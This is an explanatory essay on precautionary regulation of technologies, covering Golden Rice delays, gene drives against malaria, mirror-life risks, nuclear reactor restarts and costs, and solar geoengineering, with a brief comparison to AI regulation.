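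Officials can also be required to estimate the benefits that would be lost under a restriction. The case of nitrites shows why this helps. In the 1970s scientists found that these preservatives can form substances that cause cancer, but nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. American agencies weighed both risks and rejected a ban. In 1978 they ordered bacon producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable levels of the cancer-causing substances, and it was still protected against botulism.

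Such a duty does not always favour industry. A 1981 presidential order required American agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules. When the EPA did this for leaded petrol, it found that the benefits of removing lead far exceeded the costs, and by 1986 it had cut the permitted amount by about 90%. The European Commission has a looser duty, the "innovation principle", to consider how new rules affect innovation. Kaivanto considers this compatible with mild versions of the precautionary principle, but notes that EU institutions have no agreed definition of it.

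### The comparison with AI

Both sides apply the nuclear comparison to artificial intelligence. Andreessen treats the fate of reactors as a warning against slowing AI. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) uses it as evidence that societies can refuse a valuable technology, though it also estimates that American restrictions on reactors lead to thousands or tens of thousands of deaths a year. But AI may not resemble reactors in the ways that matter. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, a far worse outcome than any reactor accident. Staged trials may also be less useful for general-purpose AI because, as Kaivanto points out, regulators cannot credibly estimate the harm from either error for a system with so many possible uses.

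## Engineered crops, gene drives and mirror life

Engineered organisms differ widely on the five questions used to compare technologies with nuclear power, though people often debate genetic engineering as if it were one technology. They differ most on whether anyone can stop them and undo their effects. A farmer can replace an engineered crop with a different one next year. A gene drive could spread a genetic change through a wild species across a continent. If bacteria built from mirror-image molecules escaped and survived, it might be impossible to get rid of them.

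### The pause at Asilomar

The scientists doing genetic engineering were the first to restrict it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria related to those in the human gut. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next.

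They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous had to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into rules for the researchers it funded.

Scientists then tested the fears. In one experiment, they put the complete DNA of a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The mice almost never became infected, although a tiny dose of the virus itself would have infected them. Specialists in infectious disease also concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of bacteria could not cause an epidemic. The institutes relaxed the rules in 1979 and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed no special approval.

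The pause delayed some research by months or a few years, but American regulators still approved the first engineered medicine, human insulin, in 1982. Some participants, including James Watson, later called it an overreaction, but they were relying on evidence that nobody had in 1974. The pause had a high quasi-option value because waiting sacrificed little and scientists could learn what they needed in sealed rooms. The rules also loosened when the results came in, whereas Switzerland has repeatedly extended its ban on engineered crops.

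### The record of engineered crops

Farmers have grown engineered crops on a large scale since 1996. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed about 900 studies and found no good evidence that food from these crops is riskier than other food. It also compared disease trends in North America, where people had eaten such food for two decades, with those in western Europe, where they mostly had not, and found no differences that suggested the crops were causing disease. However, the committee found that weeds resistant to weedkiller had become a serious agricultural problem, because many farmers who grew herbicide-tolerant crops sprayed the same weedkiller year after year.

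The benefits are better documented for some traits than for others. In 2014 Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies and found that engineered crops raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%. Insect-resistant crops accounted for most of the reduction in pesticide use.

The case of StarLink corn shows how far people can recall an engineered plant. American regulators had approved the corn only for animal feed because they could not rule out that its insect-killing protein might cause allergies. In 2000, campaigners found it in taco shells, and companies withdrew about 300 products. Government scientists examined people who reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the corn had caused them. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1% of American corn land, yet inspectors kept finding traces of it for several years.

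The other case was a grass for golf courses, engineered to tolerate the weedkiller glyphosate. During trials in Oregon in 2003, wind carried its pollen up to 21 kilometres and its seeds beyond the test fields. The grass lives for years, has wild relatives nearby and gains an advantage wherever people spray glyphosate. The company tried to eradicate it, but it was still growing along irrigation canals more than a decade later. The damage has been modest, but the grass supports Taleb and colleagues' claim that nobody can recover an escaped gene. It doesn't support applying their argument to every engineered crop, since corn rarely survives without cultivation.

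The risk of a new crop trait spreading to other plants depends more on the trait and the crop's wild relatives than on how scientists produced it. In Malaysia, a company has applied to test an engineered rice that tolerates the herbicide glyphosate and resists disease. A coalition of 61 organisations objected, mainly because the new genes might reach ordinary and wild rice (Ng, 2026, *Malaysian farmers, environmental groups call for rejection of GMO rice trial*). The worry is reasonable for a herbicide-tolerant plant. But Malaysian farmers already grow a rice that breeders made tolerant to a different herbicide without genetic engineering, and resistant weedy rice has appeared in their fields.

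### Golden Rice and the 1.4 million life-years

Golden Rice contains added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists made a prototype in 1999, but by the early 2010s no country had approved the rice for planting. Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* that India had lost at least 1.4 million life-years because of a ten-year delay.

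The figure of 1.4 million life-years is based on an earlier estimate that India loses about 2.3 million disability-adjusted life-years a year to vitamin A deficiency. This unit adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness, weighted by severity, so the 1.4 million includes blindness and disease as well as death. The calculation uses the earlier study's pessimistic scenario, in which Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of these life-years annually, or 9% of the total.

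Wesseler and Zilberman then added up all the future savings, discounted at 3% a year, from a programme starting in 2002 and from one starting in 2012. The totals are 5.57 million and 4.14 million life-years, a difference of about 1.42 million, or 2.04 million without discounting. Some of this loss would fall after 2012, because farmers would have adopted the rice gradually and a programme that started in 2012 would still be catching up, though Wesseler and Zilberman describe it as the loss over the past decade.

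They also calculated how much harm India's government must have feared for the delay to make sense. Let N be the net benefit of introducing the rice at once, about $2.76 billion if each life-year is worth $500. Let μ be the discount rate, h the yearly rate at which decisive information arrives, and q the probability that the feared harm turns out to be imaginary. Waiting is the better choice if the feared harm is greater than

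N × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h).

The threshold is about $1.7 billion when μ is 0.02955, h is 0.1 (an expected wait of ten years) and q is 0.5. It falls as h rises, because waiting is more attractive when an answer is expected soon. Wesseler and Zilberman infer that opponents gain most by raising new objections just before a decision.

"The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition" calls the $1.7 billion an indicator of that power, but its model cannot identify who or what caused the delay. The model assumes that the rice was ready in 2002 and attributes all delay after that to fears about its use. If the rice was not ready, the model would wrongly attribute delays caused by breeding difficulties to the opposition.

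### Why the rice was late

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover argue that the rice was not ready. In 2016 they found little evidence that activists were to blame for the delay. Stone told his university's news service, WashU (2016), that the rice had not succeeded in test plots in the Philippines, where the leading research was taking place, and that nobody had submitted it to the country's regulator. Breeders were struggling to produce golden strains that yielded as well as ordinary ones, according to WashU's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*. Four years later, Stone and Glover called it "silly" to claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002, in an article quoted in WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020).

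The history of the rice supports them on this point. The first version contained about 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram, and scientists did not announce lines with roughly 20 times as much until 2005. The International Rice Research Institute, which led the work in the Philippines, then spent years on a line that turned out to yield less than ordinary rice. Indian researchers later found that the inserted DNA had disrupted a gene the plant needs for normal growth, and the institute switched to another line.

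Campaigners have drawn too much from Stone and Glover's work, which shows that breeding was slow but doesn't show that opposition had no effect. The Genetic Literacy Project, an advocacy site that favours biotechnology, complained about this misreading after 107 Nobel laureates criticised Greenpeace over the rice in 2016. Protesters destroyed a test field in the Philippines in 2013. Regulation also made breeding mistakes take longer to fix, because regulators approve each insertion of DNA separately. Developers had to choose one line early, and when it failed they had to repeat years of tests. In a reply to critics, Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) maintained that "misguided regulations" had caused the loss of millions of healthy life-years.

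No one has separated these causes, but the estimate depends on how much each contributed. At 204,000 life-years a year, if breeding problems explain eight of the ten years, regulation and opposition account for about 400,000 lost life-years in India instead of two million. The health benefit is also uncertain. A trial of vitamin A capsules in about a million young children in northern India, published in 2013, found that deaths fell by only about 4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier, smaller trials had found a much larger effect.

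### The Philippine ruling

The cause of the more recent delay in the Philippines is easier to identify. Food regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada, the United States and the Philippines cleared Golden Rice between 2018 and 2019, according to PhilRice, the Philippine government rice institute that developed the local variety. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial planting.

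On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals in Manila revoked that permit, along with one for an eggplant engineered to resist insects. The petitioners included Greenpeace and Masipag, an organisation of farmers and scientists. The court cited the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, as Inquirer's *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops* reported. The judges thought conflicting scientific views raised severe concerns about health and the environment, according to *Philippine court blocks GMO 'golden rice' production over safety fears* (2024).

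The Rio Declaration uses nearly the same words to rule out lack of full certainty as an excuse for delaying precautions. The court instead treated it as a reason to stop a product that regulators had already reviewed. No new food, including conventionally bred rice, could meet a demand for certainty. The ruling also fails Steel's test of consistency because it did not weigh the restriction against the vitamin deficiency the rice was meant to reduce. In *More National Scientists, Academicians and Top Scientists Signed* (2024), the country's science academy, NAST PHL, objected that the decision "unnecessarily delays" overdue innovations.

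PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the ruling was still in force and the review unfinished, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Filipino farmers meanwhile planted 741,000 hectares of engineered corn, which the ruling does not cover. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that regulators approved another engineered rice, with extra iron and zinc, in April 2026. Anyone who wants to grow it commercially now faces the risk of a similar lawsuit.

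The fear behind the Philippine delay is probably unfounded, though it is unclear how many people the delay harms. Stone and Glover, drawing on surveys and interviews with more than 115 Filipino rice farmers, think forecasts of the rice's benefits overestimate farmers' willingness to plant it. But letting farmers try it carries little risk. Rice mostly pollinates itself, beta-carotene in the grain gives a wild plant no obvious advantage, and farmers could go back to their old seed the next season.

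### Europe's new rules

The European Union has recently relaxed its rules for some engineered plants. In 2018 its highest court ruled that its main law on genetically modified organisms, which dates from 2001, also covers plants made with newer methods such as gene editing, which can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without adding DNA from another species. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of member governments adopted a regulation that exempts many of these plants. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028.

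The regulation divides the plants into two categories, summarised in the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 covers plants whose genetic changes are limited in number and type and could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Once an authority confirms that a plant qualifies, the law treats it much like any other, except that developers must list it in a public database and label the seed bags, and organic farmers may not use it. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes, and these plants still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change.

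This rule is better than one based only on the method, because it also depends on what the plant does. Excluding herbicide-tolerant plants is consistent with the American experience of resistant weeds. But the line between the old and new laws is harder to justify. Plants with genes from species they could not breed with, such as Golden Rice, stay under the 2001 law. The European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that a foreign gene might bring specific risks and that nothing indicates the old requirements need changing. Yet the three-decade safety record comes almost entirely from crops with foreign genes. The case for gene-edited plants depends more on their similarity to conventionally bred ones.

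Officials must still confirm that each new plant qualifies, and they can take emergency measures against a dangerous one. Friends of the Earth Europe therefore overstated the change when it said that the Parliament had removed "all types of safety checks", in a statement reprinted in GMWatch's *Reactions to EU deregulation of new GMOs* (2026). The group's concern about traceability is better founded. Laboratories sometimes cannot distinguish an edited plant from one with the same natural mutation. If a category 1 plant proved harmful, officials would have to find it through seed records, which would slow a recall.

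The legislators left out animals, fungi and microorganisms because scientists know less about them. The 2001 law therefore still applies to a gene-edited mosquito.

### How a gene drive spreads

An animal normally has a 50% chance of inheriting a given copy of a gene from a parent, so a gene that neither helps nor harms its carriers tends to stay about as common from one generation to the next. A gene drive raises these odds. The most studied kind carries instructions for CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In the cells that produce eggs or sperm, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. A parent that inherited one copy then passes the drive to nearly all its offspring.

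Suppose scientists release mosquitoes with two copies of a drive until they make up 1% of a population. Assume that the copying always works, that mosquitoes mate at random and that the drive does its carriers no harm. A mosquito's eggs or sperm will lack the drive only if the mosquito inherited the ordinary gene from both parents. So if a share w of gene copies is ordinary in one generation, the share in the next is w². The ordinary share starts at 0.99 and falls to 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92 over the next three generations. After n generations it is 0.99 raised to the power 2ⁿ.

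| Share of gene copies | At release | After 3 generations | After 6 | After 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gene, no effect on carriers | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ordinary gene that costs carriers 20% of their offspring | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Gene drive | 1% | 8% | 47% | 99% |

If the copying works 90% of the time, the drive needs only one more generation to pass 99%. Malaria mosquitoes can have about a dozen generations a year, so a drive could take over a single well-mixed population in roughly a year. Spreading between villages would take longer, especially where mosquitoes nearly disappear in the dry season. Cells also sometimes repair the cut so that the gene still works but the site CRISPR targets has changed. The drive can't copy itself into the changed gene, which will spread instead if the drive harms mosquitoes.

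A gene drive can spread even though it harms its carriers, so it can reduce a whole population. In 2018 scientists at Imperial College London tested a drive in caged populations of malaria mosquitoes. The drive makes females infertile when they inherit two copies, and the populations died out within 7 to 11 generations. Other researchers want to leave the mosquitoes alive and spread a gene that stops them from transmitting the parasite.

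### Malaria and the risk of release

Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them African children under five, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). If a gene drive prevented a fifth of these deaths, each year of delay would mean about 120,000 more deaths, roughly a hundred times the yearly toll that Jarvis and colleagues first attributed to Germany's nuclear phase-out.

The calculation has the same weakness as the one for Golden Rice, because nobody can release a technology before it is ready. No one has yet released a gene drive in the wild, and some of the delay is for research that would be needed even if everyone approved. The gain from a gene drive would also be smaller because bed nets, drugs and two new vaccines already prevent many deaths, though mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides and parasites to drugs.

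The ecological risk is real but probably limited. Only a few of the roughly 3,500 mosquito species carry most of Africa's malaria, and ecologists have found no predator that depends on those few. But another insect might take their place and spread other diseases, and a gene drive could pass to closely related species through interbreeding. If the drive worked for ten years and then failed, malaria could return to people who had lost much of their immunity.

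Undoing a release would be difficult. Scientists have proposed releasing a second drive to overwrite the first, but this would leave the second drive in the wild, and nobody has tried it outside a laboratory. Mosquitoes also cross borders, so a release in one country could spread the drive to its neighbours, whether or not they had agreed to it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who helped propose CRISPR gene drives in 2014, warned in 2017 that a self-spreading drive is likely to behave like an invasive species. He argued against using such drives for ordinary conservation, but thought malaria was serious enough to be a possible exception.

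Engineers can design a gene drive to limit its own spread. A "daisy-chain" drive is split into several parts, each of which helps the next to spread, but nothing helps the first. The first part gradually disappears from the population, and then the others stop spreading. Other drives spread only if they start above a certain share of the population, so people could remove them by releasing enough ordinary mosquitoes. Both designs would make small trials much safer, but they would also require releasing many more mosquitoes, a serious disadvantage when a disease is spread over thousands of remote villages.

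### Burkina Faso and the conservation vote

Target Malaria, a research group with much of its funding from the Gates Foundation, has tried to work toward a gene drive in stages. In 2019 it released several thousand sterile male mosquitoes in a village in Burkina Faso. They were genetically modified but carried no drive. The next stage was a strain that produces mostly male offspring. It also has no drive, and its genes would disappear from the wild after some generations.

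The researchers released the first of these mosquitoes in August 2025, with permission from the country's biosafety agency. Local groups had campaigned against the project for years, and false claims about it had spread online. On 22 August the military government suspended all of Target Malaria's work in the country, closed its facilities and ordered the destruction of its samples. A lack of consent is a good reason to stop a project. But the suspension was a poor precaution against irreversible harm, because the trial would have ended by itself and could have shown how engineered mosquitoes behave in the wild.

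Two months later the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and environmental groups, voted on engineered organisms at its congress in Abu Dhabi. The members adopted a policy on synthetic biology, a broad term for redesigning living things. The policy neither endorses nor rejects the technology, and calls for judging each use separately and with precaution. The members also narrowly rejected a proposed moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species, including those with gene drives.

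Neither vote could bind governments, but a moratorium would have made it harder to get permission and money for trials. It would also have treated self-limiting mosquitoes and self-spreading drives alike. The policy that passed is close to what governments agreed in 2018 under the UN's biodiversity treaty, which was to ask for case-by-case assessment and, where appropriate, the consent of local communities.

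Research has continued elsewhere in Africa. In December 2025 a team in Tanzania reported in *Nature* that it had engineered local mosquitoes to suppress malaria parasites taken from infected children. The mosquitoes stayed in a secure laboratory, and the team kept the parts of the gene drive separate so that it could not spread by itself.

### Why scientists asked each other not to make mirror life

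Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and some scientists think that making one is more than ten years away and would be very expensive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*.

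In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and colleagues published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. The group included specialists in immunity, ecology and plant disease, and two Nobel laureates. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes their conclusion that mirror bacteria could cause "unprecedented and irreversible harm". The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. Adamala was one of these researchers, who had less reason than most to exaggerate the dangers of work they had given up.

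Immune systems detect many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror microbe might escape much of that detection. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) lists immune evasion, followed by disease in people, other animals and plants, among the risks the scientists described. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack mirror ones. If so, mirror bacteria could spread through many ecosystems as an invasive species, and nobody could retrieve them.

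Each step is uncertain. The most obvious reason for doubt is food, since much of what ordinary bacteria eat has the wrong handedness for a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues thought there might be enough nutrients without a handedness to support one. They could not rule out a catastrophe, though they did not claim that one was likely, and they asked that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong evidence shows that these would be safe.

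### What people would forgo

The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so drugs made from them could last longer. Chemists can make many of these molecules without mirror cells, and Adamala and colleagues want that work to continue. The main practical benefit of mirror bacteria would be to produce the molecules more cheaply. If mirror bacteria were never made, biologists would also lose a way to study why life on Earth uses one handedness.

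Comparing expected losses shows how much this matters. Suppose that medicines made by mirror bacteria would save a million lives, and that an escape would kill a billion people. Restriction is the better choice if the chance of such an escape is above about 0.1%. If chemists could supply 99% of those medicines anyway, the forgone benefit falls to 10,000 lives and the threshold to about 0.001%. Nobody can estimate the probability that precisely, but the case for restriction can rest on a very large possible loss and a small benefit, even if the loss is not infinite.

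Manson objects to the catastrophe principle because a remedy might itself cause a catastrophe. This objection is also weak here, since it is hard to name a disaster that only mirror bacteria could prevent. The decision comes close to meeting Gardiner's conditions for planning around the worst case, because people would give up little by not making them.

Most of the disagreement is about how far the restrictions should go. The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image proteins, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are a long way off and that limiting the underlying research could sacrifice useful medicine. Other critics think the warning relies too much on speculation. These objections are stronger against restricting mirror-image molecules than against banning mirror organisms. A rule that treated the two alike would repeat the mistake of treating vitamin-enriched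 rice as if it posed the same risk as an escaped weed.

### What official bodies have decided

By 2025 there was wide agreement that mirror organisms should not be created. The title of Ireland (2026), *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, comes from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that nearly everyone agrees. In February 2025 many participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar backed the call not to create mirror life. Scientists discussed the subject again at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June and later in Manchester, where they still disagreed about how to handle earlier stages of research, according to ECOticias. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at making mirror organisms.

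WHO added its own warning on 5 February 2026. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) summarises WHO's advice as continuing to explore useful mirror molecules while drawing clear red lines around organisms that can reproduce. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning do not believe that anyone is now actively trying to make them. Both can be true if the early work could lead to mirror bacteria but has other aims.

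None of these decisions has the force of law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could lead to government regulation of the most important enabling technologies. A voluntary system worked reasonably well after Asilomar, when only a few laboratories could do the experiments, but it is less reassuring when a single laboratory could endanger everyone. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, a co-author of the technical report, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed".

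### Recall, worst case and the cost of waiting

| | Engineered crops | Gene drives | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people recall it? | Usually within a few years; much harder if the plant has wild relatives and the trait helps them | Probably not, unless the design limits itself | Almost certainly not, if it survives in the wild |
| Plausible worst case | Contaminated food, resistant weeds and losses to farmers | Lasting ecological change across many countries, or a return of malaria if the drive fails | Deadly infections in people, animals and plants worldwide |
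| Cost of waiting | Possibly large where a crop would reduce malnutrition or insect damage | Perhaps 100,000 lives a year or more, once a drive is ready | Small, as long as research on mirror molecules continues |

The lesson from nuclear power applies best to engineered crops. Any harm from either technology is mostly local, and people who go without it continue to suffer from a problem it could reduce. The comparison fails for mirror life, because the worst case has no clear limit and forgoing it would not lead people to use a harmful substitute, as forgoing reactors leads them to burn coal.

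Gene drives are the hardest of the three cases because releasing one too soon and waiting too long could both do great harm. Self-limiting trials would reduce the danger of releasing one too soon, though they can't show everything about a drive that keeps spreading. The balance between these risks may also change. If vaccines and bed nets halved malaria deaths, waiting for a gene drive would lead to about half as many deaths, but a released drive would be no easier to recall.

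## Nuclear power and solar geoengineering as climate decisions

Closing nuclear reactors to prevent a meltdown can work against efforts to limit climate change, because a government may burn more coal or gas to replace them. Governments that fear severe warming therefore have a reason to keep their reactors and perhaps build more. In December 2023, eight months after Germany closed its last reactors, more than 20 countries promised at the UN climate conference in Dubai to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050.

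Keeping a working reactor, restarting a closed one and building a new one have very different costs. The losses from the slowdown seem to settle this conflict in favour of reactors, but the historical argument combines these three decisions.

### Keeping, restarting and building

The costs below come from *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), the investment bank Lazard's annual comparison of American power plants. For new plants, they are *levelised costs*, the average price per megawatt-hour (MWh) that a plant would have to earn over its life to repay everything spent on it. For a working reactor, whose owner paid for construction long ago, they include only the costs of running and eventually dismantling it. The last two columns use the midpoint of each range and the European death rates for coal and gas.

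| Option | Cost per MWh, unsubsidised | Electricity for $1 billion | Deaths prevented if it replaces coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a working reactor | $26–36 | 32 TWh | 810 |
| Restart a closed reactor | About $71 | 14 TWh | 350 |
| Build a large reactor | $175–255 | 5 TWh | 120 |
| Build onshore wind turbines | $37–99 | 15 TWh | 370 |
| Build a solar farm | $40–98 | 14 TWh | 360 |
| Build a solar farm with batteries | $61–156 | 9 TWh | 230 |
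| Build an efficient gas plant | $51–129 | 11 TWh | 240 |

Keeping a sound reactor running is the easiest of the three decisions to defend. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* gives an average cost of $33.74 per MWh for the American fleet in 2024, including continuing investment in the plants. This agrees well with Lazard's range. Power from new wind and solar farms typically costs about twice as much. Closing a reactor also means using new clean power to replace its output when that power could have replaced coal or gas, as happened in Germany.

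Several governments have reconsidered such closures. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law in May 2025, and two reactors will run until 2035, although three older ones still closed in 2025. Taiwan shut its last reactor, also in May 2025. In an August referendum, about three-quarters of those who voted wanted to restart it, but turnout was too low for the result to count. In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake in January 2026, but owners had already dismantled too much for a quick reversal.

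Restarting a closed reactor is harder, and nobody has yet finished restarting one whose owner had begun to decommission it. American companies are trying at three plants: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. The federal government is lending them up to $4.4 billion to restore 2.25 gigawatts of capacity (ABC News, *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers*, 2026). Up to $1.9 billion of that is for Duane Arnold (Proctor, *DOE Closes $1.9-Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant*, 2026).

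All three closed before their licences expired, largely because their electricity was too expensive. Fear of radiation had little to do with it. Replacing Duane Arnold with cheaper sources, including wind, was expected to save customers in Iowa $300 million. Demand from data centres brought the plants back, rather than a change in attitudes to radiation, and technology companies have agreed to pay a premium for the output of two of them.

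Palisades is the furthest along. Its owner, Holtec, bought it to dismantle it but changed its plans before doing anything irreversible. Inspectors later found cracks in more than a thousand of the tubes that carry hot water through its steam generators, and Holtec had to repair them. In September 2026 a fuel assembly tilted over during loading, and work stopped until engineers built a machine to retrieve it. By 30 November all 204 assemblies were in place, but the reactor was still cold and had months of tests ahead (World Nuclear News, *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart*, 2026). Crane's owner hopes to produce power before the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026). In September the NRC found that restarting Crane would have no significant environmental impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*,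 2026).

If the three plants ran 90% of the time, they would generate about 18 TWh a year. That would prevent roughly 440 deaths a year if it replaced coal, or about 50 if it replaced gas, which is the more likely alternative for a new data centre. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the owners are not spending enough on safety, since engineers designed these plants for the weather of the 1970s. Duane Arnold closed two months early because a windstorm damaged it. Lyman's objection is a reason to set conditions on a restart, and possibly to refuse one, but it applies equally to old reactors that never closed.

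Japan's restarts are different because most of its reactors had been kept intact by their owners. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that 15 of the 54 reactors that existed before the Fukushima accident had restarted by June 2026. The latest is a unit at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, which belongs to Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. The unit's spent fuel pool is already 88% full, and three Japanese plants will run out of room for spent fuel within five years. *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reports that Tokyo Electric Power has postponed the restart of a second unit after discovering a construction problem.

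### Why new reactors are a separate question

Power from a new reactor in the United States costs about three times as much per MWh as power from a new wind or solar farm. Lazard's range for the cost of new nuclear power is based on a single project, the two reactors that opened at Vogtle in 2023 and 2024. Together they cost about $35 billion, or $15,700 per kilowatt including interest. The top of the range is for the first reactor and the bottom is for the second, which experts told Lazard was about 30% cheaper to build. If a third were another 30% or so cheaper, its power might cost about $125 per MWh. But nobody has ordered one, and the workers who learned at Vogtle are dispersing.

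Smaller reactors have also been expensive so far. Lazard estimates a cost of $214 per MWh for three small or advanced projects, but calls the number highly illustrative because none will open before 2030. In 2025, Ontario approved four small reactors at Darlington for C$20.9 billion, or about C$17,000 per kilowatt.

Comparing costs per MWh favors solar power, which produces nothing at night. To adjust for this, Lazard added the cost of enough backup capacity to cover the hours when a grid is most likely to run short, using the rules of six American grid operators. The totals run from $87 per MWh for wind in the Midwest to $167 for solar with batteries in the region around Pennsylvania, all below the lowest figure for a new reactor. These totals still don't give the price of a steady supply all year, and the backup may be a gas plant.

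The case for new reactors is strongest for eliminating the last part of a country's emissions. In 2018, Nestor Sepulveda and colleagues modelled power systems with no carbon emissions and found that including a clean source available at any hour, such as nuclear power, lowered the cost of electricity by 10–62%. Without one, the grid needs a large surplus of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries to get through a dark, windless week. Batteries have become much cheaper since then in most of the world, so the upper figure is probably out of date. In the United States, however, tariffs on Chinese cells helped raise the cost of the cheapest four-hour battery systems from $115 to $210 per MWh in 2026.

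Cheap government loans help reactors more than solar, but they don't make reactors the cheaper choice. If investors accepted a return of 4.2% instead of 7.7%, Lazard's average cost of electricity from a new reactor would fall from $215 to $130 per MWh, while solar would fall from $69 to $53. Reactors are cheaper than solar at China's construction costs, which are a small fraction of Vogtle's, and Chinese companies are still starting to build new reactors.

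Pielke attributes much of the American problem to federal rules that treat reactors more harshly than gas plants, and notes that 16 states restrict new reactors. Some of his numbers are too high. He says each year of review before construction adds $700 million to a $10 billion project, but this is true only if the owner has borrowed the whole sum before construction starts. His point about tax credits is better. A company receives them only after its plant opens, and at 8% interest, a credit that arrives after 12 years is worth half as much as one that arrives after three.

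None of this contradicts the estimates of lives lost since the 1970s. Those estimates compare reactors with the coal plants that utilities were building then, but utilities can now also buy wind turbines and solar panels, which kill about as few people as reactors do. Construction time also matters. If a region can replace a coal plant with solar power and batteries in two years or with a 1-gigawatt reactor in 12, waiting for the reactor means ten more years of coal smoke and nearly 2,000 more deaths. Even if societies gave up reactors too easily, spending a billion dollars on something other than reactors may now do more good in most of North America and Europe.

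### How particles would cool the planet

Cheap clean power can slow warming but cannot quickly reverse it, because the carbon dioxide already in the air stays there for centuries. This is why some scientists study solar geoengineering, which would reflect more sunlight back into space.

The best-studied method of solar geoengineering imitates the cooling effect of large volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would carry sulphur dioxide to the stratosphere, about 20 kilometres up, or twice as high as airliners fly. Over several weeks the gas would turn into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which scatter some sunlight back into space. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by about half a degree over the next year.

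The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly another 4 watts of heat. Reflecting only about 1.7% of that sunlight would restore the balance. To cool the planet by 1°C, aircraft would have to deliver about 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Wake Smith, who has studied the aircraft needed, estimated in 2020 that this would cost about $18 billion a year, which a single large country could afford.

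Rain removes particles from the lower atmosphere within days, but it doesn't form in the stratosphere, so the droplets last about a year there. If that is their average lifetime, 37% remain a year after the flights stop and 5% after three years. The cooling is therefore easy to end, but the flights have to continue for as long as people want to offset the warming, which could be centuries unless they also remove carbon dioxide.

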